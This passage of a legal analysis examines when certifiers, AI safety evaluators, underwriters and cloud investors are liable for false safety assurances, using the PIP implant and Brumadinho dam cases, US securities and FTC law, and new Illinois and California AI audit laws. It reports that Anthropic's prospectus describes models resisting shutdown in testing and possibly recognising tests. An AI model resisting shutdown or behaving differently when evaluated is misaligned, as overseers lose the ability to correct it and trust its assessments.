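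The case protects certifiers less than it first seems to. Spain sued over pollution and cleanup costs, and nobody asked the court what ABS would have owed an injured sailor. French judges were also much harsher on the certifier in a similar disaster. In the same year, France's highest court upheld the criminal conviction of the Italian classification society RINA, which had carelessly renewed the certificate of the *Erika*, a corroded tanker that sank off Brittany in 1999.

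English courts distinguish more openly between personal injury and property loss. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a classification society's surveyor let a cracked ship sail on after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo within days. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because the shipping industry already had an elaborate system for dividing such losses. Three years later, in *Perrett v. Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. An injured patient suing in England would rely on *Perrett*, while a hospital claiming for damaged equipment would have to explain why *Marc Rich* did not defeat its claim.

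### The breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. To sell them in the EU, it needed a certificate from a *notified body*, a private certifier that a government authorises to check medical devices. PIP used the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Doctors noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and the fraud came out in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, and patients then sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

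Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, which had reviewed PIP's quality system and made announced visits but had not tested the implants or checked its purchasing records. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law imposed no general duty on notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to test devices, examine business records or make unannounced visits. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate can remain in place. The court added that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left the conditions for damages to national law.

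Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim, because nothing showed that TÜV had received a warning sign. But in 2020, in a suit brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body can in principle be liable under German law for harm to patients. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine what TÜV had done wrong.

French courts found warning signs at the same company. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), judges in Aix-en-Provence pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The same court had found no fault at all in 2015, but a higher court later overturned that judgment, according to a press release from the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021).

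In May 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), confirmed that once there are signs of trouble, a certifier must check the devices, check the records of raw materials, or visit without warning. But it also partly overturned a lower court's ruling that had blamed TÜV for PIP's certification from April 2001. It held that the ruling contradicted itself, because the fraud had begun at the end of 2002 and the lower court had found that a careful auditor would have spotted the discrepancy in November 2004. A better audit then could not have helped a woman who had received her implants in 2003.

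In the latest French decision, in January 2026, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, most of them British, final damages of €6,000 to €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Courts had previously awarded only advance payments. The women's lawyer expects a series of similar decisions over the following two years.

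### The Brumadinho dam

In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certifier separate from TÜV Rheinland, declared Vale's mining-waste dam at Brumadinho stable. The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, killing 270 people, or 272 counting the unborn children of two victims.

The allegations are much worse than a missed discrepancy. ECCHR, a human-rights group that helped bring a criminal complaint in Germany, says in its *Factsheet* (2026) that several other firms had refused to certify the dam because of its defects. Internal emails suggest that the subsidiary's staff feared losing Vale's business if they refused too. Criminal investigators say the staff then lowered their own standards until the dam reached the required safety factor. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It told Estado de Minas (*Brumadinho*, 2026) that the declarations had followed Brazilian law and technical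 standards, that the dam was stable at the time, and that the parent company had no part in issuing them.

In a civil case in Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are claiming more than €600 million from the parent company, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). The court began hearing engineers from TÜV SÜD on December 2, 2026, and a decision is unlikely before 2027. One Brazilian engineer testified that he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. That testimony could hurt the claim against the parent, but the claimants' lawyer says the Brazilian staff had doubts and gave the German engineer a presentation before the decision to certify. The judges will apply Brazilian law, so even a clear victory would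 do little to clarify when a certifier is liable under German law.

The two sides also disagree about causation. Brazilian law required a stability declaration twice a year, and without one the operations had to stop. The claimants argue that a refusal would have led to evacuations, restrictions and public warnings, according to *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) by their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below the dam, so an evacuation could have protected the people there even though a refusal would not have repaired the dam. TÜV SÜD replies that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between the certificate and the collapse, and that an official inspection two months earlier raised no safety concerns.

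### What the patients would have to prove against E

The outcome of these cases depended largely on what the certifier had agreed to check, what warning signs it had, who relied on it, and whether refusing to certify would have prevented the harm. Suppose that E tested carelessly and wrongly reported that D's safeguards worked.

E's lawyers will look first at its contract. If E agreed to test whether the agent could tamper with hospital networks, it should have recognised that the work protected patients. If it agreed only to measure the model's hacking skill for D's researchers, the patients' case is much weaker. E also tested an earlier version, so if D introduced the flaw afterwards, E can argue that D is to blame, as UL did when it blamed the manufacturer's brazing.

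Proving carelessness would be difficult without agreed standards, but E couldn't defend itself just by showing that other evaluators work the same way. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case where a tugboat's owner failed to take reasonable care because the tug had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. They argue that courts can give weight even to voluntary AI standards when deciding what was reasonable. Evidence of warning signs would help the patients more than general criticism of E's methods. If E made 10,000 attempts to break the safeguards and D's logs recorded only 6,000, something was wrong with the logs or the test, and E should have found out which. PIP's gel records were a similar warning.

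The way an AI agent fails may help patients sue D without helping them sue E. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main legal rule for developing and releasing the general-purpose models behind modern AI. Negligence is flexible and takes account of a risky activity's benefits to others as well as its dangers. But patients may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that if a model does something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, the claimant should get to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. An agent that tampers with a hospital network would fit this proposal well. The tampering would be much weaker evidence that E was careless, because even a careful two-week test can miss a flaw.

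Reliance is easier to prove than in the financial cases, but the patients have to choose the right rule. If a hospital connected the agent because of E's report, the patients have a good claim under section 311. Condition (c) of section 324A requires reliance by the client or the victim, so under that condition the patients would do better to show that D relied on E, for instance by cancelling its own tests. Condition (b) probably fails if D kept its own safety team, because many courts require the assurer to have replaced the client's efforts rather than added to them. Whether condition (a) is met depends on whether the court follows *Hempstead* or *Patentas*.

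### Would an accurate report have stopped the release?

Causation may be the patients' biggest problem. PIP needed a certificate to sell its implants in Europe, and Vale needed one to keep operating, but D needs no approval from E to release its agent in the United States. D could have disagreed with a damning report and released the agent anyway. If the contract allowed, D could also have kept the report secret, and no hospital would have known about it.

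The patients must therefore prove what D or the hospital would have done, and that this would more likely than not have prevented the injury. D's safety framework would be useful evidence if it promised not to release an agent whose safeguards had failed an outside test. Proof that D had once delayed a model for that reason would be stronger evidence. The patients don't have to show that D would have abandoned the agent, because fixing the flaw would also have prevented the injury. They could also win by proving that the hospital would have learned of E's bad findings and would have refused to connect the agent without a favourable report.

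Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that a careful test would have found the flaw, and a 60 per cent chance that D would then have fixed it or held back the agent. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 42 per cent, so E would argue that the patients lose. But American juries usually consider the parts of a claim one at a time and rarely multiply probabilities, so the patients might well win.

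E might add that D could have hired a more accommodating evaluator. This is realistic, since Vale allegedly found a willing certifier for the Brumadinho dam after others had refused. The argument is unattractive for E because it implies that evaluators' approval is worth little, but the patients would still need evidence that D would have listened to E.

The question could be simpler for European patients if the AI system were part of a medical device that needed a notified body's certificate, because a refusal would legally keep the device off the market. Notified bodies also have less excuse for missing a fraud than TÜV Rheinland had, because the EU regulation that replaced the directive requires them to visit unannounced at least once every five years.

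## When do investors have a claim against auditors, underwriters or cloud backers?

Federal securities law gives American investors rights that patients and business customers don't have. People who buy shares in a public offering can sometimes recover from the banks that sold the shares, or from an expert named in the prospectus, without proving that anyone lied or was careless. Investors who can't use that rule usually have to prove fraud, and since 1994 the Supreme Court has sharply limited which third parties they can sue for it.

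### Public offerings

A company that offers shares to the American public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed to include. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the document, the *underwriters* (the banks that sell the shares to the public) and certain experts. Buyers don't have to prove scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness), and they usually don't have to prove that they relied on the statement.

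Suppose D goes public and repeats in its prospectus that an outside evaluator confirmed its safeguards. If that is false, an honest mistake won't excuse D. The banks and directors can avoid liability through the *due diligence defence* if they prove that they investigated reasonably and then believed the prospectus on reasonable grounds.

The leading case on this defence is *Escott v. BarChris* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys and went bankrupt in 1962, the year after it sold bonds to the public. A federal court in New York held the underwriters liable because they had accepted management's answers without checking them against the company's own records. It also held the auditor, Peat Marwick, liable. The accountant Peat Marwick sent to look for recent changes had no experience of the bowling industry and verified none of the answers he was given. A bank that asks D's safety team whether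 the safeguards work and accepts their "yes" without checking would fail to establish the defence for the same reason. If it asked for E's report, it would learn that E had tested an earlier version.

The banks don't have to prove that they investigated any part of the prospectus that rests on an expert's authority, only that they believed it and had no reasonable ground to doubt it. But they can't ignore warning signs. In 2004, after the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed, a judge ruled that its underwriters could not rely on its audited accounts alone, because a jury might think that WorldCom's unusually low costs compared with its rivals' should have made them suspicious.

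So D's banks would like E to appear in the prospectus as an expert, because they would then have less to check, but E has good reasons to refuse.

### Why an assurer might refuse to be named

Section 11 applies to accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him". No court appears to have decided whether that includes AI evaluators, but an evaluator that sells technical judgments is similar enough to an engineer that it should assume that it is covered.

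An expert is liable under section 11 only if it consented to being named as the author of part of the registration statement, or of a report used in connection with it, and then only for that part or report. The accounting firm that audits D's accounts therefore isn't liable under that section for what D writes about safeguards. If E consents to the use of its report, it can defend itself by showing either that it investigated reasonably and reasonably believed what it wrote, or that D misrepresented the report.

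An expert can easily avoid this liability by refusing consent, as the major credit-rating agencies did in 2010. Until then, SEC Rule 436(g) had let companies put these agencies' ratings in a registration statement without the agencies' consent, and it protected the agencies from section 11. Congress repealed the rule that July to make the agencies more accountable, and they responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings. Another SEC rule required companies that sold bonds backed by car loans and similar debts to disclose the ratings in the prospectus, so that market briefly froze. Within days the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend action against it for leaving the ratings out, and in November they extended this relief indefinitely. The agencies went on rating bonds, and investors could still find the ratings outside the prospectus.

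An AI assurer could refuse even more easily, since American securities law doesn't specifically require a developer to include an evaluator's findings in its prospectus. D could also write that its own management had concluded that the safeguards work, after considering outside evaluations. Under SEC staff guidance, a company that adopts a conclusion as its own in this way doesn't need the expert's consent. Investors would then be reassured by the mention of outside evaluators but would have no section 11 claim against any of them. (English law has a similar rule, under which an outside expert is responsible only for the part of a prospectus that it authorised.)

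### When an opinion misleads

Most safety statements involve judgment, so D would probably argue that it had only given an opinion. The Supreme Court addressed this argument in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued, alleging that the company had taken kickbacks from drug makers.

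Justice Kagan wrote for the Court that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if it knows that the government disagrees. It doesn't have to mention every doubt, and Kagan's example of one it could leave out was a junior lawyer's objection to a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

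If D writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate", a reasonable investor would probably assume that somebody had tested the version on sale. D could mislead investors by leaving out that nobody had tested it, or that E had found a way around the safeguards. Leaving out one tester's hunch, after months of favourable results, would probably not be misleading, as with the junior lawyer's objection. Courts also read an opinion together with the warnings around it, so a developer that explains the limits of its tests is much better protected. The same rules would apply to an assurer that lets a prospectus include its own opinion.

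### Fraud suits against third parties

Section 11 covers only the registration statement. Investors misled by a system card, an interview or an evaluator's website normally have to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5, including scienter. Under *Tellabs* (2007), before they can see the defendant's files, they must also allege facts that make guilty intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.

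Reliance, however, can be easier to prove than in an ordinary negligence suit. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed investors to presume reliance when a public falsehood affected the price of a widely traded share. California's courts refused to allow that presumption for ordinary tort claims in *Mirkin*. So if E knowingly published false test results that raised D's share price, D's shareholders could sue E under federal law even if they had never read the results. E might reply that it wrote for researchers and had nothing to do with share trading, but that would sound weak if the results came out a week before D's public offering.

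Investors will find it much harder to sue someone who only helped with D's falsehood. Lower courts let investors sue for aiding and abetting until the Supreme Court stopped them in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994). Central Bank was the trustee for land-secured bonds that a public authority had issued to fund a property development. One of the underwriters warned the bank that the land's appraisal was out of date, and the bank's own appraiser thought the values looked optimistic. The bank agreed to put off an independent review until after the next bond sale, and the authority defaulted before the review was finished. The Court held, by five votes to four, that investors could not sue the bank for aiding a fraud because the statute behind Rule 10b-5 does not mention aiding. An evaluator that agreed to put off a worrying test until after D's share sale would benefit from the same ruling.

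In *Stoneridge* (2008), investors argued that two suppliers of the cable company Charter had committed fraud themselves. Charter had overpaid the suppliers for set-top boxes, and they returned the money by buying advertising from Charter, which made its revenue look larger. The suppliers allegedly signed misleading documents to hide this. The Court still ruled for the suppliers, because investors had relied on Charter's accounts and knew nothing of the suppliers' conduct.

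*Stoneridge* is relevant to cloud companies because they often both pay AI developers and sell to them. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) describes Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google as increasingly circular. Circular deals are lawful, and Anthropic disclosed these. But if another developer misreported such a deal, its investors could not recover from the cloud company just because the cloud company had signed the contract.

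In *Janus* (2011), the Court decided who "makes" a statement. A fund manager had allegedly helped write misleading prospectuses for legally separate mutual funds. The Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement's content, and over whether and how to publish it, makes that statement. This helps an evaluator that edits D's sales page. E might be responsible under state negligence law for replying "looks fine" to the draft, but D would still be the only maker of the statement under Rule 10b-5. If D published a signed letter from E with E's permission, E would be the maker of the statements in the letter.

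*Lorenzo* (2019) closed part of this gap. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed potential investors that a client had $10 million in confirmed assets, knowing that the client had written off almost all of them. His boss had supplied the content, so Lorenzo had not made the statements in the *Janus* sense. The Court held that he had still committed fraud by sending statements he knew were false. Cloud company C could face the same claim if it sent D's safety claim to investors knowing it was false. Private investors would still have to prove that they relied on what C did, which the SEC did not have to prove against Lorenzo. In *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York also declined to extend *Lorenzo* to people who merely took part in preparing a false statement.

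The SEC can also sue helpers whom private investors can't sue. In 1995, the year after *Central Bank*, Congress restored the SEC's power to sue people who knowingly assist a fraud, and in 2010 it extended that power to reckless helpers. The SEC must prove that someone else broke the law and that the defendant substantially assisted the violation. It can seek penalties, an order against future violations and repayment of profits. If E recklessly supplied D with bad test results for a fraudulent share sale, the SEC could sue E even though the investors could not. The SEC may pass the money on to investors, but they can't force it to bring the case. An evaluator's fee is also likely to be tiny compared with investors' losses.

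### Does a cloud company control the developer it invests in?

Investors could avoid most of these obstacles by showing that a cloud company controlled the developer. Under section 15 of the Securities Act and section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a person who controls a company that breaks the securities laws can be liable along with it. The SEC defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means.

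Amazon is a good test case because it is both one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and one of its main suppliers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the public offering at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent. But neither company can vote its shares. The shares become voting shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon also has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. Amazon could own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its loan notes into shares, but the additional shares would carry no votes either.

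An investor would do better to argue that Amazon controls Anthropic by contract. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in instalments tied to computing-capacity milestones. According to NDTV Profit, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company this dependent on a supplier might find it hard to refuse it anything.

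That probably isn't enough. Large lenders and suppliers often have leverage over their customers, and courts usually want evidence that they used it to run the business. In *Schlifke v. Seafirst* (1989), for instance, a federal appeals court refused to treat a bank as controlling an oil and gas partnership it had helped finance. The contract with Amazon restricts how Anthropic spends its money but doesn't obviously affect what it says about safety. An investor would have a much better case against a cloud company that had made an instalment depend on a model's release date, or had rewritten the developer's safety claims.

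Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have far more control over the company than Amazon does. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It would be a more natural target for a control claim than Amazon, but it owns no equity in the company and might have little money to pay damages.

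A controller has a defence under section 15 if it neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to believe the facts that made the developer liable. Section 20(a) protects a controller that acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The federal appeals court in New York also requires investors suing under section 20(a) to show that the controller took part in the wrong, but the one in California doesn't.

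A cloud company's own shareholders can sue it over its own statements. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy* reports that Microsoft shareholders have sued the company's leaders over statements about its AI products and its partnership with OpenAI. The reported allegations concern copyright and competitiveness rather than safety. But if Amazon or Google told its own investors that an AI partner's models were safe, while knowing they were not, those investors could bring an ordinary Rule 10b-5 claim.

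### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). No court has found a false statement in the prospectus, and no investor suit over the offering appears to have been reported by early December.

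Most of the reported safety statements are warnings. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and says it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. The company also says that people may get around its automated safeguards or that someone may disable them by accident. In a September draft quoted in Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), it called models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that new models may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them properly.

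An investor would struggle to base a section 11 claim on statements like these. Under *Omnicare*, a company that says its tests may miss something gives readers less reason to assume the tests are conclusive. The founders' letter to investors is more positive. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its description of Anthropic as "a deeply values-driven organization", but that phrase is probably too vague to sue over.

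Warnings don't protect a company that presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court revived a fraud suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, because investors alleged that it had repeated general warnings about security after discovering a privacy flaw in its social network. Anthropic did describe some actual incidents to investors. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to try to infiltrate about 30 targets, and that Anthropic's own models had tried to resist shutdown in testing.

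The blogger thezvi still objects to the tone of the prospectus, and thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the danger considerably and treated aligning its models as a routine problem. The tone is fair to debate, but an investor who sued would have to identify a false statement or a missing fact.

The evaluator METR made a more specific criticism in November, shortly before the offering. It said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The risk report is separate from the prospectus, so an investor misled by it would normally have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter. Anyone who bought in the offering would also have to explain why the report misled them after METR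 had publicly corrected it.

METR faces little risk of liability under section 11. It would have to have consented to the use of its findings, and press coverage of the filing mentions no such consent. Working inside the company isn't enough to make an evaluator liable for a prospectus. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it would gain very little by taking on part of the risk of an $81.3 billion share sale. A commercial evaluator might be more willing. Reuters reports that Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty could charge for the risk and could afford to pay some damages.

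The underwriters are more exposed to claims. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of more than 20 banks, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. If no evaluator agreed to be named as an expert, the banks had to investigate the safety statements themselves or pay somebody to help. A careful bank would have read METR's November findings and asked whether the prospectus needed changes. Each bank's liability is normally capped at the total price of the shares it underwrote.

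Seven drafts of the filing are now public, so investors may also learn what the banks and the company chose to change. A deal lawyer who compared the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) concluded that the SEC's staff had made Anthropic remove several boasts about its growth, but the SEC's review doesn't guarantee that the remaining statements are true. If a safety warning had disappeared between drafts, an investor's lawyer would want to know why.

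Two further rules limit what investors could recover under section 11, even if they proved that a prospectus was false. Damages start from the price the buyer paid or the offer price, whichever is lower, and exclude any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17. Someone who bought at the opening price and sold at the close lost $14.33 a share but would recover nothing, because they sold above the offer price. If the shares had fallen to $60, a buyer could recover at most $23 a share, minus any part of the fall that the defendants proved had another cause.

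Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is easy for someone who bought directly from an underwriter but could be very hard for someone who bought on the stock exchange. The Business Times reported that holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day. If those included unregistered shares, a later buyer might be unable to tell which kind they had received.

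| Defendant | Claim | Mental state investors must prove | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor or evaluator named in the prospectus with its consent | Section 11, for its own part only | None | It investigated reasonably and believed its statement, or the company misrepresented it |
| Auditor or evaluator that publishes a false report elsewhere | Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | It believed the report, even if it was careless |
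| Auditor or evaluator that only helps with the developer's falsehood | None for investors; the SEC can sue for aiding and abetting | The SEC must prove knowledge or recklessness | It was at most careless, or its help was not substantial |
| Underwriter | Section 11, for the whole registration statement | None | It investigated reasonably; for experts' parts, it had no reason for doubt |
| Cloud company that is also a large shareholder | Section 15 or 20(a), if it controls the developer | None under section 15; some courts require participation in the wrong under section 20(a) | It had no control, or it acted in good faith without knowing the facts |
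| Cloud company that repeats the developer's falsehood to investors | Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | It believed the claim, or investors did not rely on its conduct |

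## What do consumer protection law and the new AI audit laws require of third parties?

Unlike the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no express general power to sue people who help others deceive. It can still act against an assurer that itself makes a false statement or gives another company the means to deceive. Illinois and California have begun to regulate AI auditors directly, although neither state's new law sets a fine for an auditor that does its job badly.

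### False seals and the FTC

The closest precedent for a false AI safety seal is the FTC's 2014 case against TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices and let the sites display its seal. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed to an order barring further misstatements about its certification process.

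The FTC did not have to show that any of those websites had mishandled personal data, because the false statement was about TRUSTe's own work. If E promised to retest every new version of D's agent and didn't, E would also deceive customers, even if the safeguards worked.

The FTC can also use an older theory called *means and instrumentalities*. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer had sold underwear with labels such as "merino" although much of it was mostly cotton. The labels misled many shoppers, though shopkeepers understood them. The Supreme Court let the FTC stop the labels even though Winsted never dealt with the shoppers. The FTC treats this as primary liability because the supplier created the deceptive label.

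TRUSTe faced a charge of this kind too. It was a nonprofit until 2008 and gave its clients wording that said so. After it became a for-profit company, it kept recertifying clients whose privacy policies still called it a nonprofit. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from this charge because the wording had been true when TRUSTe supplied it. She thought the charge came too close to aiding and abetting.

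The same disagreement returned when the FTC applied the theory to generative AI. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that drafted customer reviews. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, a user could type a few words and get a detailed review containing specifics the user had never supplied. The commissioners voted three to two to bring the case. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented, arguing that the tool had lawful uses and that a company doesn't break the law merely because a customer might misuse its product. The FTC finalized its order against Rytr in December 2024. A year later, with Ferguson as chairman, it set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

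No court ruled on Rytr, and the older cases about deceptive labels still stand. If an evaluator gives a developer a "safeguards verified" badge without verifying anything, the badge is much like Winsted's label, and the evaluator could be responsible for it even if only the developer showed it to customers. If the evaluator writes an accurate report and the developer misquotes it, the evaluator has supplied nothing deceptive, and after Rytr the FTC seems unlikely to pursue the evaluator.

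D might also quote E's opinion in an advertisement. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which set out how the agency interprets the law, an expert endorser should have examined the product as thoroughly as other experts normally would. An endorser may be liable for a claim that it knows or should know is deceptive. The advertisement should also disclose any payment that customers wouldn't expect, and many wouldn't expect D to have paid for an "independent" evaluation.

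The FTC's powers are limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the FTC has also had much more trouble recovering money for the people who were deceived. Its main statute covers companies that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, so it probably doesn't cover a genuine nonprofit evaluator such as METR.

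The FTC can also act against infrastructure providers for *unfair* practices, even when nobody has made a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Qchex, a website that created and sent checks for its users without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Users had drawn more than 150,000 checks on accounts that Qchex later froze for fraud. The court refused to treat Qchex as only the maker of a tool, because it had created and delivered the checks itself. A cloud company that kept running and selling D's agent after repeated attacks on hospitals would be in a similar position, though one that had only rented machines to D would have a better defence.

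State consumer laws often resemble the FTC Act, and many also let buyers sue. So far the states seem to have focused on developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes California's November suit as one against OpenAI, and no evaluator or cloud company appears to be a defendant.

### Illinois makes developers hire an auditor

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

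The auditor's job is to check whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Illinois act, not whether its models are safe. But section 10 requires the developer to follow its own safety framework and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who follows the text therefore has to consider whether D's safety statements were true.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. These rules would bar a cloud company that owns shares in D from auditing it. But D could still choose its own auditor and replace it the following year, which can put pressure on even a nonprofit auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reports.

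The developer must show the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material deviations;
- the developer's internal controls;
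- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- the people who did the work and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact the copy only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

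The Illinois General Assembly's bill penalises only large developers. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement the bill forbids can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. Suppose E becomes D's auditor in 2028 and, without opening any logs, certifies that D followed its framework. If D had ignored the framework, the state could penalise D, but the bill provides no penalty for E. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and victims get no new right to sue.

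### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to commission audits. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

The enacted text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. An audit of whether D follows the framework SB 53 requires would probably count. E's two-week attempt to get past the agent's safeguards probably wouldn't, because E tested the agent's behavior rather than D's compliance processes. Some evaluators may therefore never need to register for their usual work.

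A registered auditor may not audit its own work, such as a safeguard it designed for D. It also may not accept an audit if it has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable payment for the audit is allowed. No one who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at D in the past 12 months may work on the audit. Nobody may negotiate for a job with D while auditing it, but they may do so as soon as the audit is over, because the legislature dropped a proposed 12-month ban on auditors taking jobs with the companies they had audited.

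AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to state its scope, results and limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the auditor's access. Careful evaluators already do this to protect themselves, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report. Leaving out the limitations breaks the law and would also help a claimant argue that the report was misleading. The auditor only has to give the report to D. Unlike in Illinois, D has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it, so customers may see only D's description.

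The legislature also dropped an express ban on lying in audit reports. The March 2026 draft, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, said that an auditor must not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation in an audit report", but the enacted law omits that sentence. A knowingly false report would still almost certainly breach a registered auditor's duty to use objective and impartial judgment when reporting its findings, and ordinary fraud law still applies, so the omission probably matters less than it seems. But an express ban would have been easier to enforce than a duty of objectivity.

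If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer it to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates licensed accountants. Accountants who follow their own professional standards automatically satisfy many of the law's requirements.

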